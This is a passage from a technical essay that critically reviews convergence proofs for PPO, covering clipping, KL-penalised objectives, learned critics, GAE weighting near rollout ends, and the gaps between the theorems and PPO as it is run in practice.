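The required width is now of order K¹², or 10²⁴ units for 100 iterations. The exponent doubled because the step that turns a network's mean squared error into an error in the policy uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives the square root of the mean squared error. The lemma in the 2019 paper omits the square root, so its exponents are probably too low.

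Huang and colleagues conclude that the clip range ε changes only the constant in front of the convergence rate. They argue that the rate depends on the step size η, while ε determines how many of the n steps count for each action. This surprised them because they had expected ε to act like the penalty in PPO-KL.

The bound supports the stronger claim that the clip range does not affect the rate, because ε does not appear in it. This claim is less interesting, though, because the rate describes runs in which nothing is clipped. Longer runs use smaller steps while n stays fixed, so in a long enough run no ratio can reach the edge of the clip range within an iteration. If n = 10 and no advantage exceeds 1 in size, this happens once K passes about 12,000. In such runs, C equals nη for every action, and the target is the ordinary mirror descent update from the 2019 proof, with β = 1/(nη).

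In shorter runs, where clipping does act, the proof has a gap. It needs a lower bound on

$$\sum_a C(a)\,A(a)\,\big(\pi^*(a)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\big)$$

and obtains one by replacing every C with its smallest value, η. That is safe only if no term is negative. But an action that is fairly good, and that the best policy never takes, contributes a negative term.

Suppose a single state has three actions with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and advantages of 2, 0.1 and about −0.87. With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.2, the first and third actions pass their clipping limits after one step, and the second after 20. The proof requires the sum to be at least 2η, but here it is 0.86η. When nothing is clipped, all the factors are equal and this shortfall disappears. The 1/√K rate therefore still holds for long runs, but the proof does not establish how clipping affects convergence.

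The proof also quantifies the claim that wrong signs do little harm when advantages are small, using a threshold of size nη. The chance that the critic's error exceeds the threshold is at most the mean squared error divided by the threshold squared, and a wide enough critic makes this negligible. If the error is below the threshold and the true advantage is above it in magnitude, the estimated advantage has the correct sign. If both are below it, the sign may be wrong, but the resulting change in the policy is tiny. These small mistakes account for the term 2ψ in the bound.

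The reasoning about signs is sound, but the proof also assumes that C depends only on the signs of the advantages. Larger advantages reach the clip limit in fewer steps, so a critic that gets every sign right can still produce the wrong C. The claim also requires a far more accurate critic than PPO usually has, because the error threshold shrinks like 1/√K, and the critics that Ilyas and colleagues measured had large errors.

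### Exact gradients on the clipped objective

PPO takes repeated gradient steps on the clipped objective. Neither proof with networks analyses these steps, but *Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) does, for a policy that is a table of logits. In each iteration, the algorithm takes several plain gradient steps on the clipped objective and then replaces the old policy. All advantages and gradients are exact, so the algorithm has no critic and no sampling.

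Their objective also differs in that it subtracts λ times a divergence between the policy and a fixed reference policy, as in much language-model training. Reverse KL, the usual choice for language models, is KL(policy ‖ reference), and forward KL is KL(reference ‖ policy). Global convergence here means reaching the best trade-off between reward and divergence. In a one-step task with two actions that earn rewards of 1 and 0, a uniform reference and λ = 0.1, the optimal policy takes the better action only 95% of the time under forward KL, compared with more than 99.99% under reverse KL.

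The proof treats every step after the first as a policy-gradient step with an error. Part of the error comes from samples that the clip has removed. A sample can reach the clip limit only if its ratio has moved, so Liu and colleagues bound the lost gradient by a multiple of how far the parameters have moved. They bound the other errors in the same way. If the sum of the step sizes within an iteration is small enough, the iteration works almost like one exact gradient step with that sum as its step size.

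They then need to exclude flat spots away from the optimum, and they do so with a Łojasiewicz inequality, which has the form

$$\|\nabla J\|^2 \ge \text{constant} \times p_{\min}^2 \times (\text{gap to the optimum}),$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the policy gives to any action in any state. As long as $p_{\min}$ stays above some floor, a small gradient implies a small gap. Each iteration then removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, which mathematicians call linear convergence. It applies to the latest policy, so nobody has to work out which policy in the run was the best. The theorem also assumes that the task can start in any state, which ensures that no state goes unvisited.

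The forward KL term keeps every action's probability above a lower bound, because it grows without limit as any probability approaches zero and the objective never falls below its starting value. But the bound is extremely low. With ten actions and a uniform reference, the proven bound is at most 10⁻¹⁰. The convergence rate contains the square of that number, so the proof needs more than 10²⁰ iterations to guarantee that the gap shrinks by a factor of e. Raising λ improves the guaranteed rate in some cases, but it also moves the optimum further from the policy with the highest reward.

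Reverse KL stays finite when an action's probability goes to zero, so it doesn't keep probabilities above a positive lower bound. Proofs for exact policy gradients address this by showing that each logit keeps moving in a way that preserves positive probabilities. But PPO's later steps are only approximately right as a whole, and individual logits may move in the wrong direction. For this penalty, Liu and colleagues prove that the gradient goes to zero, but not how fast. They prove linear convergence to the optimum only if the starting policy is so good that every better policy keeps all its probabilities above some positive lower bound. Language-model training starts from the reference policy, which may not be nearly that good.

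The limit on step sizes in the forward-KL theorem also rules out clipping unless λ is more than about three times the largest possible advantage. At ε = 0.2 and small λ, it keeps every ratio within about 3% of 1. A smaller ε does not change this, because the permitted steps shrink with it. The theorem shows that a few small gradient steps on the same exact data do no harm. In the proof, clipping is only a source of error that the steps must be small enough to avoid.

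*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* covers more of the real algorithm but analyses convergence only to a stationary point. The table compares the four global convergence theorems with PPO-Clip as engineers use it.

| | PPO-Clip in practice | Liu and colleagues (2019) | Huang and colleagues, table | Huang and colleagues, networks | Liu and colleagues (2025) |
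|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Network of ordinary size | Extremely wide two-layer network | Table of probabilities | Extremely wide two-layer network | Table of logits |
| Update | Gradient steps on sampled data | Regression on the ideal PPO-KL policy | Mirror descent on sampled actions | Mirror descent, then regression | Exact gradient steps |
| Advantages | Noisy, from a critic | From a nearly exact critic | Exact | From a nearly exact critic | Exact |
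| Coverage of states and actions | Whatever the old policy visits | Must include what the best policy visits | Every action in every state, endlessly | Must include what the best policy visits | Every state is a possible start |
| Objective | Clipped surrogate | Surrogate with KL penalty | Clipped surrogate, signs only | Clipped surrogate | Clipped surrogate with penalty towards a reference |
| Role of clipping | Affects many samples | None | Not needed for the proof | None in long runs | None unless λ is very large |
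| Guarantee | None | Best policy in the run, at rate 1/√K | Optimal in the limit, no rate | Best policy in the run, at rate 1/√K | Linear for forward KL; only near the optimum for reverse KL |

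## What has been proved about PPO as it is actually run?

Three analyses of PPO keep both clipping and repeated gradient steps on the same sampled data, but they prove less than global convergence. Each shows that the gradient of expected reward becomes small, so the policy approaches a stationary point, which may be a poor one.

As before, K is the number of iterations, n is the number of gradient steps per iteration, and η is the step size. A run therefore makes nK updates from K batches of data.

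### Clipping and rare actions

Jin, Li and Wang (2024), in *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip*, treat clipping as an error in the policy gradient and show that it fades as the steps get smaller. They assume that the slope of each action probability changes by at most L per unit of distance in parameter space. It follows that

$$\|\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\| \le \sqrt{2L\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)},$$

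because with a steeper slope a short step could push the probability below zero. A probability near zero can therefore change only slowly in absolute terms. If the policy has moved a distance d since it collected the data, an action's ratio can leave the range from 0.8 to 1.2 only if its old probability was below about 55Ld². Halving the distance cuts this limit to a quarter.

For a policy with two actions and one adjustable logit, L is about 0.096. After the logit moves by 0.25, the bound implies that only actions with an old probability below 0.33 can be out of range. The exact cutoff is a probability of about 0.25.

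Such rare actions also contribute little to the gradient. Averaged over the old policy's choices, an action contributes at most |A| times the length of ∇π. For an action rare enough to leave the clipping range, this product is at most about 10.5L|A|d. The gradient that clipping removes therefore shrinks at least in proportion to d, the distance moved.

Jin and colleagues let the step sizes shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The squared gradient then repeatedly falls to a level proportional to the bias in the sampling and the advantage estimates. If there is no bias and the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the gradient tends to zero with probability 1.

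The speed of convergence depends on the step-size schedule. The bound on the smallest squared gradient over K iterations falls like $K^{-0.4}$ if the step size in iteration k is proportional to $k^{-0.6}$, but only like 1/ln K if the step size is proportional to 1/k. A constant learning rate, which many PPO programs use, leaves an error proportional to the step size.

Jin and colleagues suggest that PPO could beat a plain policy gradient when data is hard to collect, because PPO takes n steps per batch. Their rate does not support this, since it is n times larger for PPO for the same number of batches. The possible benefit comes from a term they omit from their notation, the initial gap in reward divided by the total length of all steps. Taking n steps per batch makes that term n times smaller.

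### How fast a batch goes stale

Döring and colleagues make this term explicit. They first bound the difference between the true gradient and the gradient g of the clipped surrogate:

$$\|\nabla J(\theta) - g(\theta)\| \le c\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}\|$$

The error is zero at the start of an iteration and grows at most linearly with the distance from the old parameters.

For example, suppose a task gives 1 point for choosing correctly in both of two rooms, and the policy does so with probability p in the first and q in the second. If p and q are the parameters, the gradient of the expected reward is (q, p). The unclipped surrogate uses the old policy's values and how often the old policy visited the second room, so its gradient stays at the old values of (q, p) however far the policy moves. The length of the gradient error therefore equals the distance moved. If both probabilities rise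 from 0.5 to 0.6, the distance and the error are both 0.14.

Clipping enlarges this error. With ε = 0.2, all the ratios reach the edge of the clip range when the probabilities reach 0.6. Just beyond that point, the clipped gradient is zero while the true gradient has a length of 0.85, so the error is six times the distance moved. With ε = 0.1, the error jumps to 11 times the distance. The factor in this example is 1 + 1/ε for any ε.

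The same factor appears in the general constant,

$$c = S^2R_{\max}\Big(\frac{8T\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3} + \frac{2T}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big)\Big),$$

where S is the greatest length of ∇log π, $R_{\max}$ the largest absolute reward and T the length of a rollout.

The first term comes from using the old policy's states and advantages. The resulting error in the gradient is proportional to the total variation distance between the policies, which in each state is at most S/2 times their distance in parameter space. The second term comes from clipping. The average of |r − 1| is twice the total variation distance, and by Markov's inequality the share of samples with |r − 1| above ε is at most that average divided by ε, which is where the 1/ε comes from.

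At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.2, the first term is about 7.9 million times T and the second is about 1,200 times T, so outdated states and advantages contribute far more to this bound than clipping does.

### Can extra steps make up for a small learning rate?

For exact gradients, the bound on the error leads to a convergence theorem. Let Δ be the gap between the starting policy's expected reward and the highest possible one, and G the greatest length of the surrogate gradient. If η is at most $1/L_J$, where $L_J$ limits how fast the gradient of expected reward can change, then

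$$\min \|\nabla J\|^2 \le \frac{2\Delta}{\eta nK} + \frac{\eta^2(n-1)(2n-1)}{6}\,c^2G^2.$$

The first term is the bound for nK ordinary gradient steps, and the second is the amount added by reusing old data. Increasing the steps per batch from 10 to 320 divides the first term by 32 and multiplies the second by about 1,200.

The best number of steps per batch is inversely proportional to the learning rate η. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the bound almost unchanged. Döring and colleagues conclude that extra steps, which need no new data, can compensate for a learning rate that is too small.

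However, a single step of size nη on each fresh batch gives the same first term and no bias, provided nη is at most $1/L_J$. Within that limit, extra steps do no better than a larger learning rate. They are still useful, because nobody knows $L_J$ for a neural network and a single step that is too large can ruin the policy.

Beyond that point, extra steps can do better than the best single step, but only in short runs. The bound for extra steps falls like $K^{-2/3}$ with the best number of steps, while the bound for gradient ascent falls like $1/K$ with the best step size.

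### The theorem about shuffled minibatches

The main theorem of Döring and colleagues uses PPO's usual shuffled minibatches instead of exact gradients. After the first minibatch, the parameters depend on samples that PPO will use again, so the remaining gradients are no longer unbiased estimates of the gradient at the new parameters.

Döring and colleagues handle this problem by comparing each sample's gradient with its gradient at the start of the iteration. The difference has a bound that holds for every sample, so it holds despite the dependence. Because an epoch uses each sample exactly once, the starting gradients average to the full-batch gradient. An epoch therefore amounts to one large gradient step plus an error. The idea comes from the theory of random reshuffling in supervised learning.

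The simplified result is

$$\min \mathbb{E}\|\nabla J\|^2 \le \frac{2\Delta}{\eta nK} + c_1(\eta n)^2 + \frac{c_2\,\eta n}{\epsilon} + \text{sampling noise} + 12\,T^2S^2b^2,$$

where n now counts all minibatch steps in all epochs of an iteration, and b is the typical bias of the advantage estimates. To get this form, Döring and colleagues set two free exponents to 1. Their proof justifies this for only one of them, but the assumption that ∇log π is bounded fills the gap for small moves.

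Under this bound, the best n is again proportional to 1/η. It is also proportional to √ε and 1/√K, so fewer steps per batch are best when the clip range is narrower or the run is longer.

The last two terms do not shrink with more training. The paper's constant for sampling noise is too small by a factor of T², because one line of the proof drops a T. With the correct constant, the noise term is the largest possible squared gradient multiplied by 12/N, where N is the number of full rollouts in the batch. If N is 12 or less, this term is at least as large as the largest possible squared gradient, so the bound rules nothing out.

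Döring and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the critic is accurate enough to keep the bias b below a fixed limit for every policy in the run. To bring the last term down to 1% of the largest possible squared gradient, b must be below about 3% of the largest advantage. They call the assumption undesirable but unavoidable, given how limited the theory of learned critics is.

They also warn that their constants are huge, as the clipping term shows. Let D be the proof's upper bound on how far the policy can move in one iteration, and suppose that true advantages obey the same bound as the estimates. With M possible actions, the clipping term is then at least 42MSD/ε times the largest possible squared gradient whenever that product is small enough to be useful. The theorem can rule something out only if SD is below ε/(42M), which is 0.0024 with two actions and ε = 0.2.

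But SD also limits how far the logarithm of any ratio can move from zero. Whenever the bound is informative, every ratio is within 0.24% of 1, so clipping never takes effect. For a language model with 100,000 tokens, the limit is 50,000 times stricter.

This result makes another simplification less important. The proofs by Döring and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues are for a rule that drops every sample whose ratio is out of range, whatever the sign of its advantage. PPO keeps the samples whose ratio has moved in the wrong direction, so a bad action whose probability has risen a hundredfold stays in the gradient with a ratio of 100. Dropping these samples too caps every ratio in the gradient at 1 + ε, which limits the length of each step. But in the range where the shuffling theorem is informative, no ratio moves far enough for either rule to drop a sample, so the two rules are the same.

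### The discount factor that programs leave out

The exact gradient of discounted return multiplies the contribution of time step t by $\gamma^t$. PPO implementations use γ to compute advantages but usually leave out this factor, so a sample from step 500 counts as much as one from the first step. With γ = 0.99, the exact formula would give the sample from step 500 a weight of 0.0066.

The omission can change the direction of an update. Suppose that raising one shared parameter gains 1 through better actions at the first step and loses 2 through worse actions at step 200. The exact formula weights the loss by 0.13, which gives a net gain of 0.73, so the parameter should go up. Without the factor, the program calculates a net loss of 1 and lowers the parameter. So even the first step of an iteration is not an exact gradient step on discounted return.

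Döring and colleagues keep the factor by storing each sample's time step in the batch. They consider omitting it harmless in practice, which is understandable because an engineer usually wants a robot to walk as well after ten seconds as after one. Their theory also covers γ = 1, where the factor disappears, but the constant in the bias bound then grows like T⁴. Ordinary PPO discounts the advantages but not the samples, so it matches neither version.

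### Advantage estimates near the end of a rollout

While working with finite rollouts, Döring and colleagues found a practical issue with GAE that they call "tail-mass collapse". GAE gives weights of 1 − λ, (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on to the estimates that use one, two, three or more real rewards. With j steps left in a rollout, only j of these estimates exist. The usual formula adds the weights of the missing estimates to that of the longest available one, giving it a total weight of $\lambda^{j-1}$.

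Their alternative rescales the weights of the j available estimates to add up to 1. The table compares the weight of the longest estimate at λ = 0.95.

| Steps left | Usual formula | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 24 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

In code, the change is one extra factor in the backward calculation:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\frac{1-\lambda^{j-1}}{1-\lambda^{j}}\,\hat A_{t+1}$$

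Rescaling puts less weight on the longest estimate, which reduces noise near the end of a rollout but gives the critic's errors more influence. If the critic were exact, the result would be correct on average with or without rescaling.

Döring and colleagues tested the change on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They used a standard PPO program with its default settings and 20 random seeds, and changed only the advantage estimates. When the program counted the steps left until the episode actually ended, PPO learned substantially faster and landed the craft sooner. When it counted the steps left until the fixed limit of 1,000, PPO performed much as it did with ordinary GAE. The first version also did well in a small test on the simulated robot Ant.

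At a true ending such as a landing, the usual formula is exactly what the original definition of GAE prescribes. No more rewards follow, so all the longer estimates equal the longest available one, and the definition's infinite sum also gives that estimate a weight of $\lambda^{j-1}$. The faster version amounts to lowering λ just before the landing. Döring and colleagues think this helped by reducing noise at the moments that matter most, which is plausible, but the learning curves alone cannot confirm it.

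The usual formula differs from the definition only when a rollout stops in the middle of a task, which is common in robotics. In a 24-step rollout, the formula gives the longest estimate for the first step a weight of 31%, instead of the 1.5% it has under the definition. The Lunar Lander test provides little evidence about whether rescaling helps in such cases.

### Policy and critic together

In practice, PPO trains the critic and the policy at the same time. Each policy update changes the correct values, so the critic's estimates become outdated. These estimates distort the advantages, which then distort the next policy update. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* bounds the critic's and policy's errors together while keeping PPO's own clipping rule.

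The algorithm in this analysis still differs from ordinary PPO. It trains the critic on the actual sums of rewards in the stored rollouts and recomputes the advantages with the latest critic before every gradient step, whereas PPO usually computes them once per iteration.

The theorem requires a coupling coefficient ρ to be below 1. With β for the critic's learning rate,

$$\rho = \text{constant}\times\Big(\frac{\eta}{\beta}\Big)^2 C_\lambda^2, \qquad C_\lambda \approx \frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

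for long tasks. The critic has to learn fast enough relative to the policy. The bound multiplies all the errors by 1/(1 − ρ), so they double at ρ = 0.5 and grow tenfold at ρ = 0.9.

The constant depends on how sensitive the values are to the policy and how easy they are to learn. If all those quantities were 1, then at γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 the condition would require the policy's learning rate to be less than about a thirty-third of the critic's. According to the paper, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a run that breaks it may still be stable.

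At λ = 1, the coupling disappears. The critic's value for the current state then serves only as a baseline, so its errors cancel on average. Only the critic's forecasts for later states can bias the gradient. But λ has to be very close to 1 before this makes much difference, since $C_\lambda$ is 0.83 at λ = 0.95 and still 0.50 at λ = 0.99.

The convergence rate applies when the settings depend on the planned length of the run. For a run of U = nK updates, the policy's learning rate must be proportional to $U^{-3/5}$ and the critic's to $U^{-2/5}$. The average squared gradient and the critic's average squared error both fall like $U^{-2/5}$. Halving them takes about 5.7 times as many updates and about 11 times as many rollouts, because the batches also have to grow.

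The experiments are small illustrations. In a two-step task, the policy's and critic's errors fell together, and the bias from the critic vanished at λ = 1, as predicted. In an eight-step task with 64 updates per batch, the critic's errors distorted the clipped gradient about five times as much when the critic learned slowly as when it learned quickly. With 16 updates per batch, clipping never took effect.

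### How little may the policy change?

The theorem also assumes that the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, averaged over the old policy's states, is at most κ at every update. To reach the rate above, κ must shrink like $U^{-2/5}$ too.

For a fixed κ, part of the bound on the squared gradient never goes away, however long the run. In a task of T steps, two of its terms add up to

$$32\,S^2A_{\max}^2\,\kappa\,\Big[(1+\sqrt{T})^2 + \Big(1+\frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big)^2\Big],$$

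where $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage estimate. The first part comes from the change in the policy and the states it visits, and the second from clipping.

The closed-loop analysis measures expected reward per time step. If true advantages satisfy the same bound as the estimates, the squared gradient cannot exceed $S^2A_{\max}^2$. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, the bracket is about 1,064 + 36, and the two terms together are about 35,200κ times that maximum. Unless κ is below about 0.00003, the resulting bound rules out no possible gradient.

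A KL divergence of 0.02, the size of the first Hopper update in the 2017 paper, is about 700 times too large. Long tasks are only part of the reason, because the same formula would require κ to be below 0.0008 even for a task with a single step.

Clipping would seldom act in a run that met the stricter limit. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance would be at most 0.0038, so on average at most 3.8% of samples could have ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2. Wang and colleagues found more than 30% on some tasks.

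A third permanent term depends on the batch size. In the basic version of the theorem, this term is below the largest possible squared gradient only if the batch contains at least 16 times as many rollouts as there are different possible rollouts. With two actions and 1,000 steps, there can be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rollouts. A second version does not depend on this number when the critic is a table with one entry per state, and the paper constructs a family of tasks in which the required data grows only polynomially with the number of steps. That version is of little use for language models, because every possible beginning of a text is a separate state and the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the text.

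### Does any of these proofs show that clipping helps?

In both 2026 papers, clipping adds an error to the bound that grows as the clip range ε shrinks. It adds a multiple of 1/ε to the constant c in the theorem for exact gradients, and a term that grows like κ/ε² for small ε in the closed-loop bound. Both bounds improve as the clip range widens and would be lowest with no clipping.

This happens because each proof limits the policy's movement by something other than clipping. Döring and colleagues use the step size and the number of steps, and the closed-loop analysis assumes the limit κ. The proofs therefore count the gradient that clipping removes as a loss, without counting the benefit of the restraint it provides.

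The closed-loop paper notes that a smaller clip range ε is therefore not automatically more cautious. This is true of the bound when κ is fixed, but in a real run, changing ε also changes how far the policy moves, as it did when Wang and colleagues tested a wider clip range.

Clipping helps in one way in the theorem about shuffled minibatches, by capping the length of each step. But the assumption that ∇log π is bounded makes this cap almost unnecessary, because a bounded gradient already keeps the probability ratios close to 1 after a small change in the parameters.

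With small changes, both arguments would also cover PPO without clipping, which did worse than a random policy in 2017. That result does not contradict the theorems, because its policy probably moved much further than they allow. But the theorems cannot explain why clipping prevented the failure. An explanation would need a proof that derives the limit on the policy's movement from ε instead of assuming it.

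### What remains outside the proofs

| Analysis | Clipping rule | Critic | What keeps the policy close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Symmetric in the proof | Any bias remains in the result | Step sizes that shrink to zero |
| Döring and colleagues | Symmetric | Bias below an assumed limit | Small steps, and few of them |
| The closed-loop analysis | PPO's own | Learns with the policy and can represent the exact values | An assumed limit on KL divergence |

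All three analyse plain gradient steps, whereas PPO programs usually use Adam. In the proofs, a small gradient means a small step. Adam rescales its steps, so the policy can keep moving at nearly the same speed even when the gradients shrink. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and 10,000 parameters, a typical step can have a length of about 0.03 whether the gradients are large or small.

The closed-loop analysis also explicitly excludes advantage normalisation, which would need its own error term, according to the paper. Several other code-level optimisations, such as value clipping and observation normalisation, are absent too.

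None of the theorems covers neural networks with unrestricted weights. Döring and colleagues and the closed-loop analysis assume that ∇log π is bounded. Jin and colleagues point out that this assumption fails even for a two-action policy whose logit is the product of two weights. They say that their own assumption, a limit on how fast the gradient of an action's probability can change, holds for this policy.

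It fails there as well. At x = 0, the slope of the probability with respect to x has size |y|/4, which grows without limit as |y| grows, but their assumption implies that no slope can exceed √(2L). All three theorems would apply to such a policy only if its weights stayed within a bounded region, which PPO does not ensure.

The proofs also assume a finite set of actions, which excludes the Gaussian policies that PPO usually trains for simulated and real robots. For these policies, ∇log π is unbounded even when the mean and standard deviation are fixed, because a sampled action can lie any distance from the mean.
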